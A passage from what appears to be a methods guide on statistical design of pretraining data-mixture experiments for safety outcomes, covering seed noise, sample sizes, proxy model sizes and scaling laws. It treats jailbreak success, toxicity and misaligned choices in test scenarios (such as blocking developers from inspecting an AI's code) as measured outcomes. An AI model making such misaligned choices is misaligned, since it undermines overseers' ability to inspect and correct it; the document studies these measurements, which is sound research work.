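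Yahia and colleagues also tested mixtures of two web datasets, training one 1-billion-parameter model on each mixture. As the share of the first dataset rose from 0% to 100% in 25-point steps, the StereoSet score went from 61.0 to 61.8, 61.4, 63.5 and 61.9. They describe this as a non-monotonic effect of mixing, but the five scores have a standard deviation of 0.95 points, only slightly more than the standard deviation of 0.84 points between seeds of the smaller models. If the noise is similar at the larger size, five runs of a single mixture would have a standard deviation of at least 0.95 points about a quarter of the time.

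Some runs go wrong altogether. Van der Wal and colleagues flagged two outliers among their fifty runs. Both had sudden spikes in training loss, and both were among the ten runs at the largest size. At that rate, a study with 12 runs would contain about two outliers. Before testing the models, the experimenter should decide to repeat any training run that has a loss spike. Otherwise, they may be tempted to discard only the runs with inconvenient safety scores.

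Post-training and decoding also add noise. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same instructions with three seeds, and measures of cognitive bias varied somewhat more across seeds than MMLU scores did. Some seeds produced almost no bias where others produced a lot, but bias scores averaged over seeds correlated strongly with those of the original fine-tuned models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five fine-tuning seeds at two sampling temperatures. At a temperature of zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, any difference in harmfulness between seeds came from training. At 0.7, random sampling added to the variation, in some cases substantially.

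Decoding noise takes the least compute to remove. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which left a decoding standard deviation of only 0.15 points.

### More pretraining runs or more post-training seeds

Repeating post-training is much cheaper than repeating pretraining, but it can only average out its own share of the noise. If *n*_B base models each get *n*_P post-training seeds, the standard error of a mixture's average score is

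√(σ_B² / *n*_B + σ_P² / (*n*_B*n*_P))

where σ_B is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and σ_P the standard deviation between post-training seeds. For jailbreak prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated these at 2.7 and 2.1 points, which gives the following standard errors in points.

| Pretraining runs | 1 post-training seed each | 2 seeds each | 4 seeds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.44 | 3.11 | 2.93 |
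| 2 | 2.43 | 2.20 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 1.79 | 1.69 |

Two pretraining runs with one post-training seed each give a smaller standard error than one pretraining run with four seeds. With only one pretraining run, the standard error is at least 2.7 points, however many post-training seeds it has.

The differences between data recipes had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about the same as the error from testing one model per recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two recipes, the two models ranked in the opposite order from the recipes' six-model averages 23% of the time. This happened 45% of the time when the recipes were less than a point apart and 0.6% of the time when they were at least eight points apart.

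The choice of judge affects these figures too. The main judge missed many refusals, so its average non-refusal rate was 53%, compared with about 28% in an audit with human labels. If that error scales every score by the same factor, the number of runs needed stays the same, because it depends only on the ratio of noise to effect. With a second judge, however, the standard deviation between recipes fell to 1.7 points while the noise hardly changed, so detecting a typical difference between recipes would take about three times as many runs.

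### The sample-size formula

To compare two mixtures, the number of runs needed for each is approximately

*n* = 2(*z*_α/2 + *z*_β)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value *z*_α/2 is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and *z*_β is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of size δ four times out of five. With σ = 3 and δ = 5,

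*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 9 / 25 ≈ 5.6

which rounds up to six runs per mixture. The 3 points are an assumption, but a reasonable one given the 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 3.4 with post-training included. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 3 points | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
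| 2 points | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 points | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 points | 28 | 11 | 3 |

The formula treats σ as known. If the experimenter has to estimate it from the same 12 runs, an ordinary *t*-test with six runs per mixture has about 74% power, and seven runs per mixture are needed to exceed 80%. Estimating σ from several mixtures at once recovers most of the lost power. The smallest entries in the table need more caution because one run per mixture gives no estimate of σ.

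Many experimenters have a fixed number of runs and need to know how small a difference they can detect. With σ = 3, the smallest difference that a test would detect 80% of the time is 11.9 points with one run per mixture, 8.4 with two, 6.9 with three and 4.9 with six.

Studies below these limits also overestimate the effects they detect. With one run per mixture, a difference has to exceed 8.3 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, a study will detect a significant difference only about 22% of the time, and that estimate will be at least two thirds too large or, very rarely, have the wrong sign.

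More seeds can't correct an error that every run shares. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of a web dataset by training 125-million-parameter models with three seeds each. A slight increase in the learning rate reversed which version did better. Training more seeds at either rate would have made the experimenter more confident in the result at that rate, but wouldn't have revealed that the result depended on the rate.

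### What one run per mixture can support

If we again assume a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, we can estimate which of Tice and colleagues' results could be repeated in a second run. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points. The fall in the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% is 8.5 times that. The rise from 45% to 51% is only 1.4 times the standard error, and two models trained on identical data would differ by 6 points or more about 16% of the time.

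Nobody has measured how much this test's results vary between seeds. The 36-point fall is significant unless the standard deviation between runs is above 13 points, which is implausibly high. The 6-point rise is significant only if the standard deviation is below 2.2 points, so we can't tell whether it is significant until someone measures that variation.

Related runs can partly make up for missing repeats. In the same project, the models given misalignment documents late in training had rates of 67% and 74%. Those results are better evidence that such documents can raise the rate than the gap between 51% and 45%. However, these models are not replicates of the 51% model, because the timing and amount of the documents were different.

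### Repeating a mixture or adding a new one

When the aim is to fit a surface, every mixture contributes to the estimate of an effect, so distinct mixtures can partly replace repeat runs. Suppose an experimenter trains one model at each of 12 equally spaced shares of toxic text from 0% to 10%, then fits a straight line. With σ = 3, the estimated difference between 0% and 10% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Comparing only the two end models would give a standard error of 4.2 points. Six runs at each end would reduce it to 1.7 points but provide no data on the shares in between.

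The gain depends on the line being right. The residuals, which are the gaps between the measured scores and the fitted ones, mix two things: noise between runs, and any difference between the true surface and the fitted function. Runs repeated on one mixture differ only through noise, which statisticians call pure error. Subtracting it separates the two:

residual sum of squares = lack of fit + pure error

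With *N* runs on *m* distinct mixtures and a function with *k* coefficients, the test statistic is

*F* = (lack of fit / (*m* − *k*)) / (pure error / (*N* − *m*))

A large *F* means that the function misses the data by more than noise can explain.

For example, an experimenter fits a quadratic in one share, with three coefficients, to eight mixtures trained once and a central mixture trained four times. The residual sum of squares is 150. The four central models score 27, 31, 29 and 33, with a mean of 30, so the pure error is 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. That leaves 130 for lack of fit, and *F* = (130 / 6) / (20 / 3) = 3.25. The threshold at the 5% level is 8.9, so the test doesn't reject the quadratic, even though the misfit per degree of freedom is over three times the noise.

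A test that estimates the noise with three degrees of freedom is weak. The table compares ways to allocate the same 12 runs when fitting a quadratic in one data source's share of the mixture.

| Design | Distinct mixtures | Degrees of freedom for pure error | *F* needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve mixtures once | 12 | 0 | No test possible |
| Eight once, the centre four times | 9 | 3 | 8.9 |
| Six mixtures twice | 6 | 6 | 4.8 |

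Two runs on each of six mixtures, as in the 4chan experiment, are therefore better for detecting a poor fit, provided the misfit shows up at those six shares. Nine distinct mixtures are more likely to include the share where something unexpected happens. The middle design is a sensible compromise for a first study of an unfamiliar property. If the developer has to choose between two mixtures, all the runs should go to those two.

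Repeating only the central mixture also assumes its noise is typical of the other mixtures. It may not be, because a rate near 5% usually varies less in percentage points than a rate near 40%. Training three different mixtures twice and six others once also takes 12 runs and gives the same three degrees of freedom, but it spreads the repeats across the range.

### Sharing seeds between mixtures

An experimenter who trains several runs per mixture can use the same list of seeds for each and compare the models seed by seed. If scores from the same seed have a correlation of *ρ* across mixtures, the variance of each difference is

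2σ²(1 − *ρ*)

A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of runs needed, from six per mixture to three. With no correlation, pairing gains nothing.

The evidence on whether pairing runs by seed helps is mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained 3-billion-parameter models with and without a short first stage on artificial sequences of brackets, using three seeds for each. The models without that stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of general tests. The gains within each seed were 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, so they varied less than the baseline scores did. On a grammar test, however, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points depending on the seed, so pairing did not establish whether the first stage raised or lowered scores.

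The safety evidence is less encouraging, because sharing initial weights or data order didn't make models more alike in which jailbreak prompts worked on them. Chang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.822 between models whether they shared only their initial weights or only their data order, and 0.823 between models that shared neither. Sharing them might still help when comparing mixtures, since the study trained all its models on the same data and measured agreement on individual prompts rather than on the overall jailbreak rate.

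Sharing seeds is worth doing because it takes no extra compute, but the experimenter should plan the number of runs as if the correlation *ρ* were zero, then estimate *ρ* from the results. The analysis must also treat the runs as pairs. With three pairs, there are only two degrees of freedom, so a difference has to reach 4.3 standard errors to be significant.

When the mixtures differ only late in training, all the models can branch from one pretraining checkpoint. Everything before the branch is then identical, which makes the comparison more precise. But a checkpoint from another pretraining run might respond differently, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison on checkpoints from at least two runs.

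### Averaging late checkpoints

A model's score also varies from one saved checkpoint to the next. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one science test ranged over 1.7 points within its last 30 checkpoints. They tested whether this checkpoint noise, which can be measured without extra training, could stand in for seed noise. They trained ten models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders, then measured checkpoint noise and seed noise on many capability tests. Across tests, checkpoint noise explained 82% of the variation in noise from initial weights and 86% of the variation in noise from data order.

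Checkpoints can therefore show which tests are noisy before anyone does repeat runs. They can't replace the repeat runs, because the two kinds of noise can differ in size even when they are highly correlated across tests, and the study didn't include safety tests.

Heineman and colleagues compare this noise with signal, which they define as the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the average score. A test with a high signal-to-noise ratio separates data recipes well. Scoring a mathematics test by bits per byte instead of exact answers raised its ratio from 1.9 to 88.6. For a capability outcome, a better metric can therefore save more runs than a better experimental design. In a safety experiment, the ratio should be calculated from models trained on the mixtures being studied, because a test that separates models by capability may not separate them by alignment.

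Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints removes some of the noise between checkpoints. In Heineman and colleagues' data, it increased the share of recipe pairs ranked in the same order at 60 million and 1 billion parameters from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average. The gain is limited because checkpoints from one run share a seed, so averaging them doesn't reduce the variation between runs. If the standard deviation is 2.7 points between runs and 1.5 between checkpoints, a single checkpoint's score has a total standard deviation of 3.1 points. Averaging five checkpoints from one run lowers this to 2.8 if their noise is independent, while averaging the final scores of two runs lowers it to 2.2.

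Neighbouring checkpoints are also more alike than independent ones, particularly once the learning rate is close to zero. If a property is still changing at the end of training, averaging checkpoints includes older values, so the averaging window should be short and the same for every mixture.

### Many comparisons and advance plans

Comparing five shares of toxic data with a clean baseline on four outcomes takes 20 tests. If the toxic data had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.25% here. Detecting a 5-point difference when σ = 3 then takes 11 runs per mixture instead of six. Naming one main outcome and testing for a trend across all the shares, instead of comparing each with the baseline, usually adds far fewer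 runs.

Picking the mixture with the lowest score similarly tends to underestimate its true value. If six mixtures are truly equal and each gets one run, the lowest score will on average be 3.8 points below the true value when σ = 3. Fitting a surface reduces this error because it also uses the scores of neighbouring mixtures, but only training the chosen mixture again and reporting the new score removes it.

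Writing the plan down before training guards against both. Chang and colleagues registered each prediction with its main measure and a rule for interpreting the result, and separately listed the analyses they chose after seeing the data. Several of their predictions failed. For example, they expected the data recipe to affect which jailbreaks worked at least as much as the pretraining seed did, but the seed had a much larger effect.

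A plan for a mixture experiment should fix:

- the mixtures, the number of runs for each and the seeds;
- the main outcome and the size of difference that matters;
- the function to fit and the comparison to test;
- the checkpoints to average;
- the rule for rerunning a failed model.

The plan should also fix when to stop adding runs. An experimenter who trains another pair of models whenever the result falls just short of significance, and stops once it passes, will have a false positive rate above the stated 5%. If the budget might grow, the plan can schedule one interim look at the results, with a stricter threshold for stopping early.

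## How small can the trial models be?

Small trial models are useful only if they rank the mixtures in the same order as larger models would. Models with 15 to 150 million parameters often come close to that ranking on loss and general capability. Those results don't necessarily carry over to safety, because a model has to be able to show a behaviour before anyone can measure how the data changed it. A short pilot before the main runs can find a workable size.

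Small models that rank mixtures in the same order as large models are enough for choosing a mixture, but not for estimating the size of each mixture's effect. Suppose three increasing shares of toxic text give toxicity scores of 10, 11 and 30 in small models and 10, 29 and 30 in large ones. The order is the same, but going from the lowest share to the middle one raises the score by 1 point in the small models and 19 points in the large ones.

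### Measuring agreement between sizes

Suppose an experimenter measures the misalignment rate for five mixtures at two model sizes.

| Mixture | Small models | Rank | Large models | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 1 | 12% | 1 |
| B | 34% | 2 | 17% | 2 |
| C | 38% | 3 | 36% | 5 |
| D | 43% | 4 | 22% | 3 |
| E | 49% | 5 | 29% | 4 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two columns of ranks. If *d* is the difference between a mixture's two ranks and *n* is the number of mixtures,

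*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The differences here are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 1, so their squares sum to 6 and *ρ* = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. A *ρ* of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

Pairwise decision accuracy is the share of mixture pairs that the small models rank correctly. Five mixtures make ten pairs, and the small models rank two of them incorrectly (C against D, and C against E), so the decision accuracy is 80%. Guessing would score 50% on average, so 80% is only 30 percentage points better than chance.

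Noise lowers both measures even when model size makes no difference. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, comparing one run of each of two mixtures ranks them correctly 68% of the time when the true gap is 2 points, 88% when it is 5 and 99% when it is 10. Agreement between sizes will therefore be higher when the mixtures' true scores are further apart.

A low correlation between safety scores at two model sizes may mean that there were too few runs, even if the models were large enough. In Chang and colleagues' jailbreak study, scores varied across data recipes with a standard deviation of 3.5 points, and a single model's score had an error of 3.4 points. If those figures held at both sizes and the recipes' true scores correlated perfectly between them, one run per recipe at each size would still give a correlation of only about 0.51, and only two thirds of recipe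 pairs would rank in the same order at both sizes. Three runs per recipe at each size would raise the correlation to 0.76.

### Evidence from loss and capability

To test proxy size for Olmix, Chen and colleagues trained models of 1, 15, 30 and 60 million parameters on the same mixtures as a set of 1-billion-parameter models, and compared average bits per byte on their capability tasks. Models with at least 15 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.89 or better with the large ones. At 1 million parameters, the correlation fell to 0.73.

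This seems to contradict RegMix, which reported using models of one million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found from RegMix's code that the models had closer to 15 million. RegMix's figure leaves out the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This table holds most of a tiny model's parameters. Chen and colleagues' 15-million-parameter model has a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens and activations 128 numbers wide, so its table alone has 12.8 million parameters. Their 1-million-parameter model has activations only 16 numbers wide. Experimenters should report parameter counts with and without embeddings, because the same label can describe very different models.

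Fitting a surface to the small runs can improve the ranking of mixtures, because it averages out some of the noise in individual runs. Mao and Du fitted three functions to RegMix's 512 small runs and used them to rank 64 mixtures at 1 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.88 for a linear function, 0.96 for decision trees and 0.98 for a quadratic without its weakest terms. The difference between the last two is too small to matter with 64 mixtures. Mao and Du resampled the 2,016 pairs of mixtures as if they were independent, but each mixture appears in 63 pairs, so their error bars for decision accuracy are too narrow. Resampling whole mixtures avoids this.

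*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 data recipes, using 100 tokens per parameter. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the 150-million-parameter models took about 2% of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter models. The smaller models' average scores on ten multiple-choice tests correctly predicted which recipe would do better at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of the 300 pairs of recipes.

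The required size varied greatly between tests. An easy science test ranked the recipes consistently using a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. A test of yes-or-no questions ranked them better than chance only when run on partly trained models of the full target size. None of eight methods for fitting curves through several sizes led to better decisions than ranking the models at one size with the same compute. However, ranking at one size can't show whether one recipe will overtake another as models grow, and the fitted trends often crossed.

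Changing the metric helped more. When Magnusson and colleagues scored two programming tests by the probability of the correct answer rather than by whether the model answered correctly, decision accuracy rose from near chance to about 80%. But on five of the ten multiple-choice tests, only the raw probability of the answers helped. On those tests, metrics that compared the right answer with the wrong ones did no better than accuracy until the trial models used nearly as much compute as the target model.

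This is a reason for caution with misalignment tests, which compare an aligned option with a misaligned one. The log-odds of the misaligned option change smoothly, but they may still be uninformative in a small model. Using the raw probability of the misaligned option wouldn't solve the problem, because that probability partly measures how familiar the model is with text about AI.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) compared the losses of small and large models across ten training datasets. The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally tracked those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. This held on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses. Models with 40 million parameters, which used 1/370 of the large models' compute, tracked them poorly on two question-answering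 tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but still closely on the other four test sets.

Six of the ten datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, so the datasets differed from one another far more than the mixtures in most safety experiments do. Khaddaj and colleagues open by asking whether removing a data source could make a model more toxic, but their language-model experiments measure only loss and accuracy.

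Even smaller models can be informative with the right metric. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave the DataDecide models worked solutions written by a much larger model. They measured how often the next token of the solution was among the small model's five most probable tokens, with more weight on common tokens. Models of 4 million parameters ranked over 85% of the pairs correctly. Patel and colleagues think this works because a model can follow a solution before it can produce one. However, they picked the metric from 80 candidates after seeing the results, so it would probably do worse on a new problem.

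Using a small model to search for the best mixture is riskier than using it to rank a fixed set of mixtures. Choi, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control*, used RegMix to choose mixtures for teaching models a few simple reasoning skills. As they searched longer, the chosen mixture kept improving for a 70-million-parameter model, but its results at 12 billion parameters rose and fell. They used few seeds, so some of this may be noise. Still, a long search tends to find mixtures that suit the quirks of the small model, and fixing the map's mixtures in advance avoids that problem.

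### How the learning rate can reverse the order

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every recipe at a given size. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues argue that this can mislead, because developers tune the settings of a large run to suit its data. They found that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed the ranking of two versions of a web dataset that differed only in how strictly a filter removed repetitive text. The ranking reversed in both loss and capability tests.

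A single training step shows how this can happen. If *η* is the learning rate, ∇ℓ is the gradient of the training loss and ∇ℓᵥ is the gradient of the loss on held-out text, the step changes the held-out loss by approximately

Δℓᵥ ≈ −*ηa* + ½*η*²*b*

where *a* = ∇ℓᵥ · ∇ℓ and *b* = ∇ℓᵀ*H*∇ℓ, with *H* the matrix of second derivatives of the held-out loss. The alignment *a* measures how far a step that helps on the training text also helps on the held-out text. The curvature *b* measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose recipe A has *a* = 1.0 and *b* = 10, while recipe B has *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 4.

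| Learning rate | Change in loss, A | Change in loss, B | Better recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.0095 | −0.0078 | A |
| 0.05 | −0.0375 | −0.0350 | A |
| 0.10 | −0.0500 | −0.0600 | B |

The ranking of the two recipes reverses at *η* = 2(1.0 − 0.8) / (10 − 4), or about 0.067. Recipe A, which is better aligned, does better below that rate but worse above it, where the penalty from its higher curvature outweighs the benefit of its better alignment.

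Real training takes thousands of steps, so this is only an intuition, but Wang and colleagues found some support for it. They added up the alignment over the first 2,000 steps for each of 23 recipes. At small learning rates, the totals for a small and a larger model had a rank correlation above 0.98.

Their remedy is to train the trial models with a very small learning rate, so that the alignment term dominates. They tested it on the same 23 recipes, ten of which were domain mixtures, and tuned the larger models' settings separately for each recipe. The rank correlation between models of 125 million and 1 billion parameters rose above 0.95. They report the small models' learning rate for this result as 10⁻⁵ in the introduction, but as 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the matching plot.

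Both values are in the range they recommend, and the broader results don't depend on which is right. For three kinds of small model, learning rates below 10⁻⁴ produced rankings whose correlation with those of a 774-million-parameter model was above 0.92, compared with less than 0.75 at the usual rates of 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³. The rankings also varied less between seeds and settled early. With one kind of small model, the correlation passed 0.95 after about a quarter of the training steps.

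### Can the remedy work for safety outcomes?

A very small learning rate produces a barely trained model. The usual optimisers move each parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so parameters move about 300 times less at a rate of 10⁻⁶ than at 3 × 10⁻⁴. Wang and colleagues say that such rates are impractical for complete training. The model's loss can still show which training text most resembles the test text. But such a model can't yet write a sentence, let alone weigh up a scenario, and post-training is unlikely to turn it into a usable assistant.

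A small learning rate also tends to hide curved effects. If domain *i* has share *p*ᵢ and gradient *g*ᵢ, the gradient for the whole mixture is Σ*p*ᵢ*g*ᵢ. The first-order effect of a step on any smooth outcome is therefore Σ*p*ᵢ*a*ᵢ, where *a*ᵢ is the alignment of *g*ᵢ with the gradient of that outcome. This is linear in the shares, so the best share of toxic text would always be at one end of the range. But in the 4chan experiment, toxicity after DPO was lowest at a share between 10% and 15%. Some curvature returns over many steps as the gradients change, but the small learning rate is meant to suppress it.

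A safety experiment should therefore train its models normally and check the learning rate separately. Retraining the two most different mixtures at half and at double the usual rate takes four extra runs at the smallest size. If the mixtures' ranking changes, the experimenter needs to tune the rate for each mixture. A change in ranking is less likely when the mixtures differ by only a few per cent of rare text. Wang and colleagues found that the best learning rate shifted among mixtures whose share of higher-rated web text ranged from 50% to 100%, a much larger difference.

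### What each safety outcome requires

A rank correlation for loss doesn't show that the same model size will work for toxicity, steerability or misaligned choices. Every model has a loss on any text, and training lowers it directly, but the safety outcomes also depend on other abilities, which may appear at different model sizes.

The same mixture may also have different effects in small and large models. Li and colleagues suggest that toxic text helps later interventions by separating the toxicity direction from other concepts. Narrow models have less room for this. By the formula for the smallest possible overlap, the largest overlap between any two of 10,000 concepts must be at least 0.088 in 128 dimensions, but only 0.020 in 2,048. If toxic text helps by reducing overlap, the best share of it could change with model width even when the mixtures rank the same by loss at both sizes.

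The sizes in the next table have given researchers usable results, but smaller models might work too.

| Outcome | What the model must be able to do | Example of a usable size |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continuations | Write recognisable phrases | 124 million (Korbak and colleagues) |
| Steerability | Represent the concept and stay fluent when steered | 1 billion (Li and colleagues) |
| Refusal of harmful requests | Follow instructions after post-training | 1 billion (Chang and colleagues) |
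| Misaligned choices | Understand the scenario and both options | 6.9 billion (Tice and colleagues) |

Toxicity is the best candidate for measurement in very small models, because a classifier can respond to single words and short phrases. But if a model's text is incoherent, its score mostly reflects how often abusive words appeared in training. The score would then rise almost automatically with the toxic share of the training data and be of little use for predicting how larger models behave. Reading a sample of the outputs is enough to spot incoherence.

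Steering needs a fluency check at each size, since strong steering made the text of Castillo and colleagues' ordinary 400-million-parameter model unreadable.

For scenario choices, the experimenter can test comprehension by adding a second question to each scenario, in the same format, whose answer the text states outright, such as which option would let the developers inspect the AI's code. If a model answers these questions at chance, any effect of the mixture on its "misaligned" choices may come from word associations. The log-odds are still worth recording, because losses can rank mixtures the same way across model sizes even when answers are at chance, but the ranking needs to be confirmed in models that pass the comprehension test.

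Simplifying the task can also reduce the model size needed. Li, Tang and colleagues could use 135-million-parameter models because they studied an artificial world of drugs, but results from such a world may not apply to ordinary text.

### A pilot before the full design

A pilot tests a few mixtures at several sizes:

1. Choose four or five widely spaced mixtures from the planned design, including the lowest and highest shares and some in between, so that the full experiment can reuse the runs.
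2. Train each mixture at two or three sizes with at least two seeds, keeping the ratio of tokens to parameters and the number of passes through each domain the same.
3. Run every test planned for the main experiment, including those after post-training or steering.
4. Check at each size whether the mixtures differ by more than the noise between runs.
5. Compare the order across sizes, separately for each outcome.

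Three mixtures are too few, because two unrelated rankings of three items have a one in six chance of being identical. The chance is one in 24 with four mixtures and one in 120 with five.

The smallest sizes add little to the total compute. If the target has 1 billion parameters, runs at 60, 150 and 400 million parameters take about 0.4%, 2.3% and 16% of the target run's compute. Training four mixtures with two seeds each at all three sizes takes about as much compute as one and a half target runs.

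Suppose such a pilot gives these average toxicity scores after steering, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Toxic share | 60 million | 150 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31 | 34 | 33 |
| 3% | 32 | 28 | 25 |
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| 20% | 33 | 23 | 18 |

With two runs per mixture, the difference between two mixtures' average scores has a standard error of 2 points. At 60 million parameters the scores span only 3 points, which is too little to rank the mixtures. The mixtures rank in the same order at both larger sizes, with at least 5 points between neighbouring ranks, so 150 million parameters looks large enough for this outcome. Ten more runs at 60 million would take about 4% of the compute of a target run and could show whether the mixture has a weak effect on scores at that size or none.

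The smallest usable model may differ between outcomes. An experimenter might use dozens of 150-million-parameter models to measure how the mixture affects toxicity, and a handful of much larger ones to test scenario choices. If two model sizes rank the mixtures differently and the gaps are well beyond the noise, the effect of the mixture depends on model size. More small runs won't resolve this, so the budget should go to testing fewer mixtures at the larger size.

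A pilot also can't rule out that the ranking of two mixtures will reverse above its largest size, and some safety gains appear only in larger models. It is therefore worth reserving two runs at the target size for the pair of mixtures whose order matters most to the decision.

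## Can the effect on a much larger model be predicted?

The effect on loss can be predicted fairly well. Formulas fitted to models of up to 1.4 billion parameters have predicted the loss of models five times larger to within a few per cent. Effects on safety outcomes are harder to predict. In one study that trained the same recipes at two scales, a change in the data reduced risky choices by about 4 percentage points in the smaller models and 19 in the larger ones.

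Most safety decisions involve a tradeoff, so they depend on the size of an effect as well as on how the mixtures rank. A developer who has to give up some capability to add a kind of safety data needs to know whether the misalignment rate will fall by 4 points or by 19.

### Scaling laws with and without the mixture

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. A common form, the Chinchilla law, is

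*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. If α is 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters halves the second term, because 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.5. An experimenter estimates the constants from small runs, then puts in a larger *N* and *D*.

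The constants depend on the training text, so this law holds for only one mixture. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, extended it in two ways. If *p*ᵢ is the share of domain *i*, their additive law is

*L* = *E* + 1/(Σ *C*ᵢ*p*ᵢ^γᵢ) + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

The joint law has the same terms, but *A* and *B* also depend on the mixture:

*A* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*p*ᵢ)^*g* and *B* = (Σ *b*ᵢ*p*ᵢ)^*k*

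For seven domains, the additive law has 19 constants and the joint law has 33. The experimenter must fit them separately for each kind of text on which loss is measured.

Under the additive law, the terms for size and tokens cancel when one mixture's loss is subtracted from another's, so the gap between any two mixtures is the same at every scale, and so is the best mixture. Under the joint law, the gap can grow, shrink or change sign with scale, so the best mixture can change too. The next table shows an invented case with *N* in millions of parameters, leaving out the terms that both mixtures share.

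| Parameters | Mixture U: 2.00 + 4.0/*N*^0.3 | Mixture V: 2.06 + 3.7/*N*^0.3 | Better mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.005 | 2.989 | V |
| 1 billion | 2.504 | 2.526 | U |
| 10 billion | 2.252 | 2.293 | U |

Mixture V works better for small models, but mixture U has the lower floor. Their curves cross at about 214 million parameters, so an experimenter who trained only models smaller than that would choose the wrong mixture for a much larger one.

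### How well the laws extrapolate

Shukor and colleagues fitted both laws to language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using 20 to 60 mixtures of seven domains at each size. They kept the learning rate constant, which let them record the loss at many token counts in a single run. When fitting, they weighted large errors in proportion to their size instead of squaring them, so a few odd runs can't dominate the fit. They also restarted the search from many random points, because with this many constants a single search can settle on a poor solution.

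They then compared the predictions with four mixtures at 3 billion parameters and one at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model was five times the size of the largest model in the fit and used about 16 times as much compute. The average error was 1.4% for the additive law and 1.3% for the joint law, but errors varied a lot between domains. The additive law was off by 0.3% on one collection of web text and by 4.5% on Wikipedia. The joint law was off by only 2.1% on Wikipedia, but the additive law was closer on five of the seven domains.

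An error of 1.3% is small relative to the loss but may be large relative to the effect of changing the mixture. At a loss of 2.5, it is about 0.03, which is more than the 0.022 gap between the two invented mixtures at 1 billion parameters. Errors that affect both mixtures equally would cancel in the comparison, but we can't tell how much cancels from a single mixture at 7 billion parameters.

Shukor and colleagues trained four other models of 7 billion parameters to test the mixtures that the additive law recommended. The recommended mixtures beat an equal split and the dataset's natural shares on the losses they were chosen to minimise. The fitted constants don't apply to those runs, which used a falling learning rate, so the runs test the choice of mixture but not the predicted size of its benefit.

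Some evidence suggests that the best mixture changes with scale. Dai and Zheng fitted their formula to models with 200 million parameters, then used it to predict the best mixtures for that size and for 700 million parameters. The mixture predicted for 700 million parameters gave the lower loss at that size. The same happened when they went from 122 million parameters to 1 billion. Adjusting the mixture for scale may bring little practical gain, though. In Shukor and colleagues' experiments on models that handle both images and text, the joint law's mixtures contained more text for larger models, but they did about as well as the additive law's fixed mixture.

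These laws need changes before they can be used in a safety experiment, for two reasons. First, the mixtures in the main fits gave every domain at least a 10% share, so the fits provide little evidence about a domain that makes up 1% of the text. Second, the laws predict loss, which changes smoothly with scale, whereas a safety outcome may stay flat until the model can show the behaviour.

### An effect that grew between two scales

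Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) give the clearest warning of this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on matters such as honesty and harm, and had a language model comment on training documents from the point of view of someone who holds those values. They inserted these comments, which averaged 53 tokens and each followed a special marker, into about a tenth of the documents. Measured by tokens, half of those documents were flagged as harmful and half were harmless. In post-training, the assistant's sample answers followed the same marker and expressed the same values. The researchers wanted the assistant to take on a character that the model had already learned.

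They trained five versions at each scale:

- The ordinary model had no comments.
- The filtered model had no comments either, and the harmful documents stayed in its batches but did not count towards the loss.
- The early model had comments throughout pretraining.
- The late model had comments only in midtraining.
- The early-and-late model had them in both stages.

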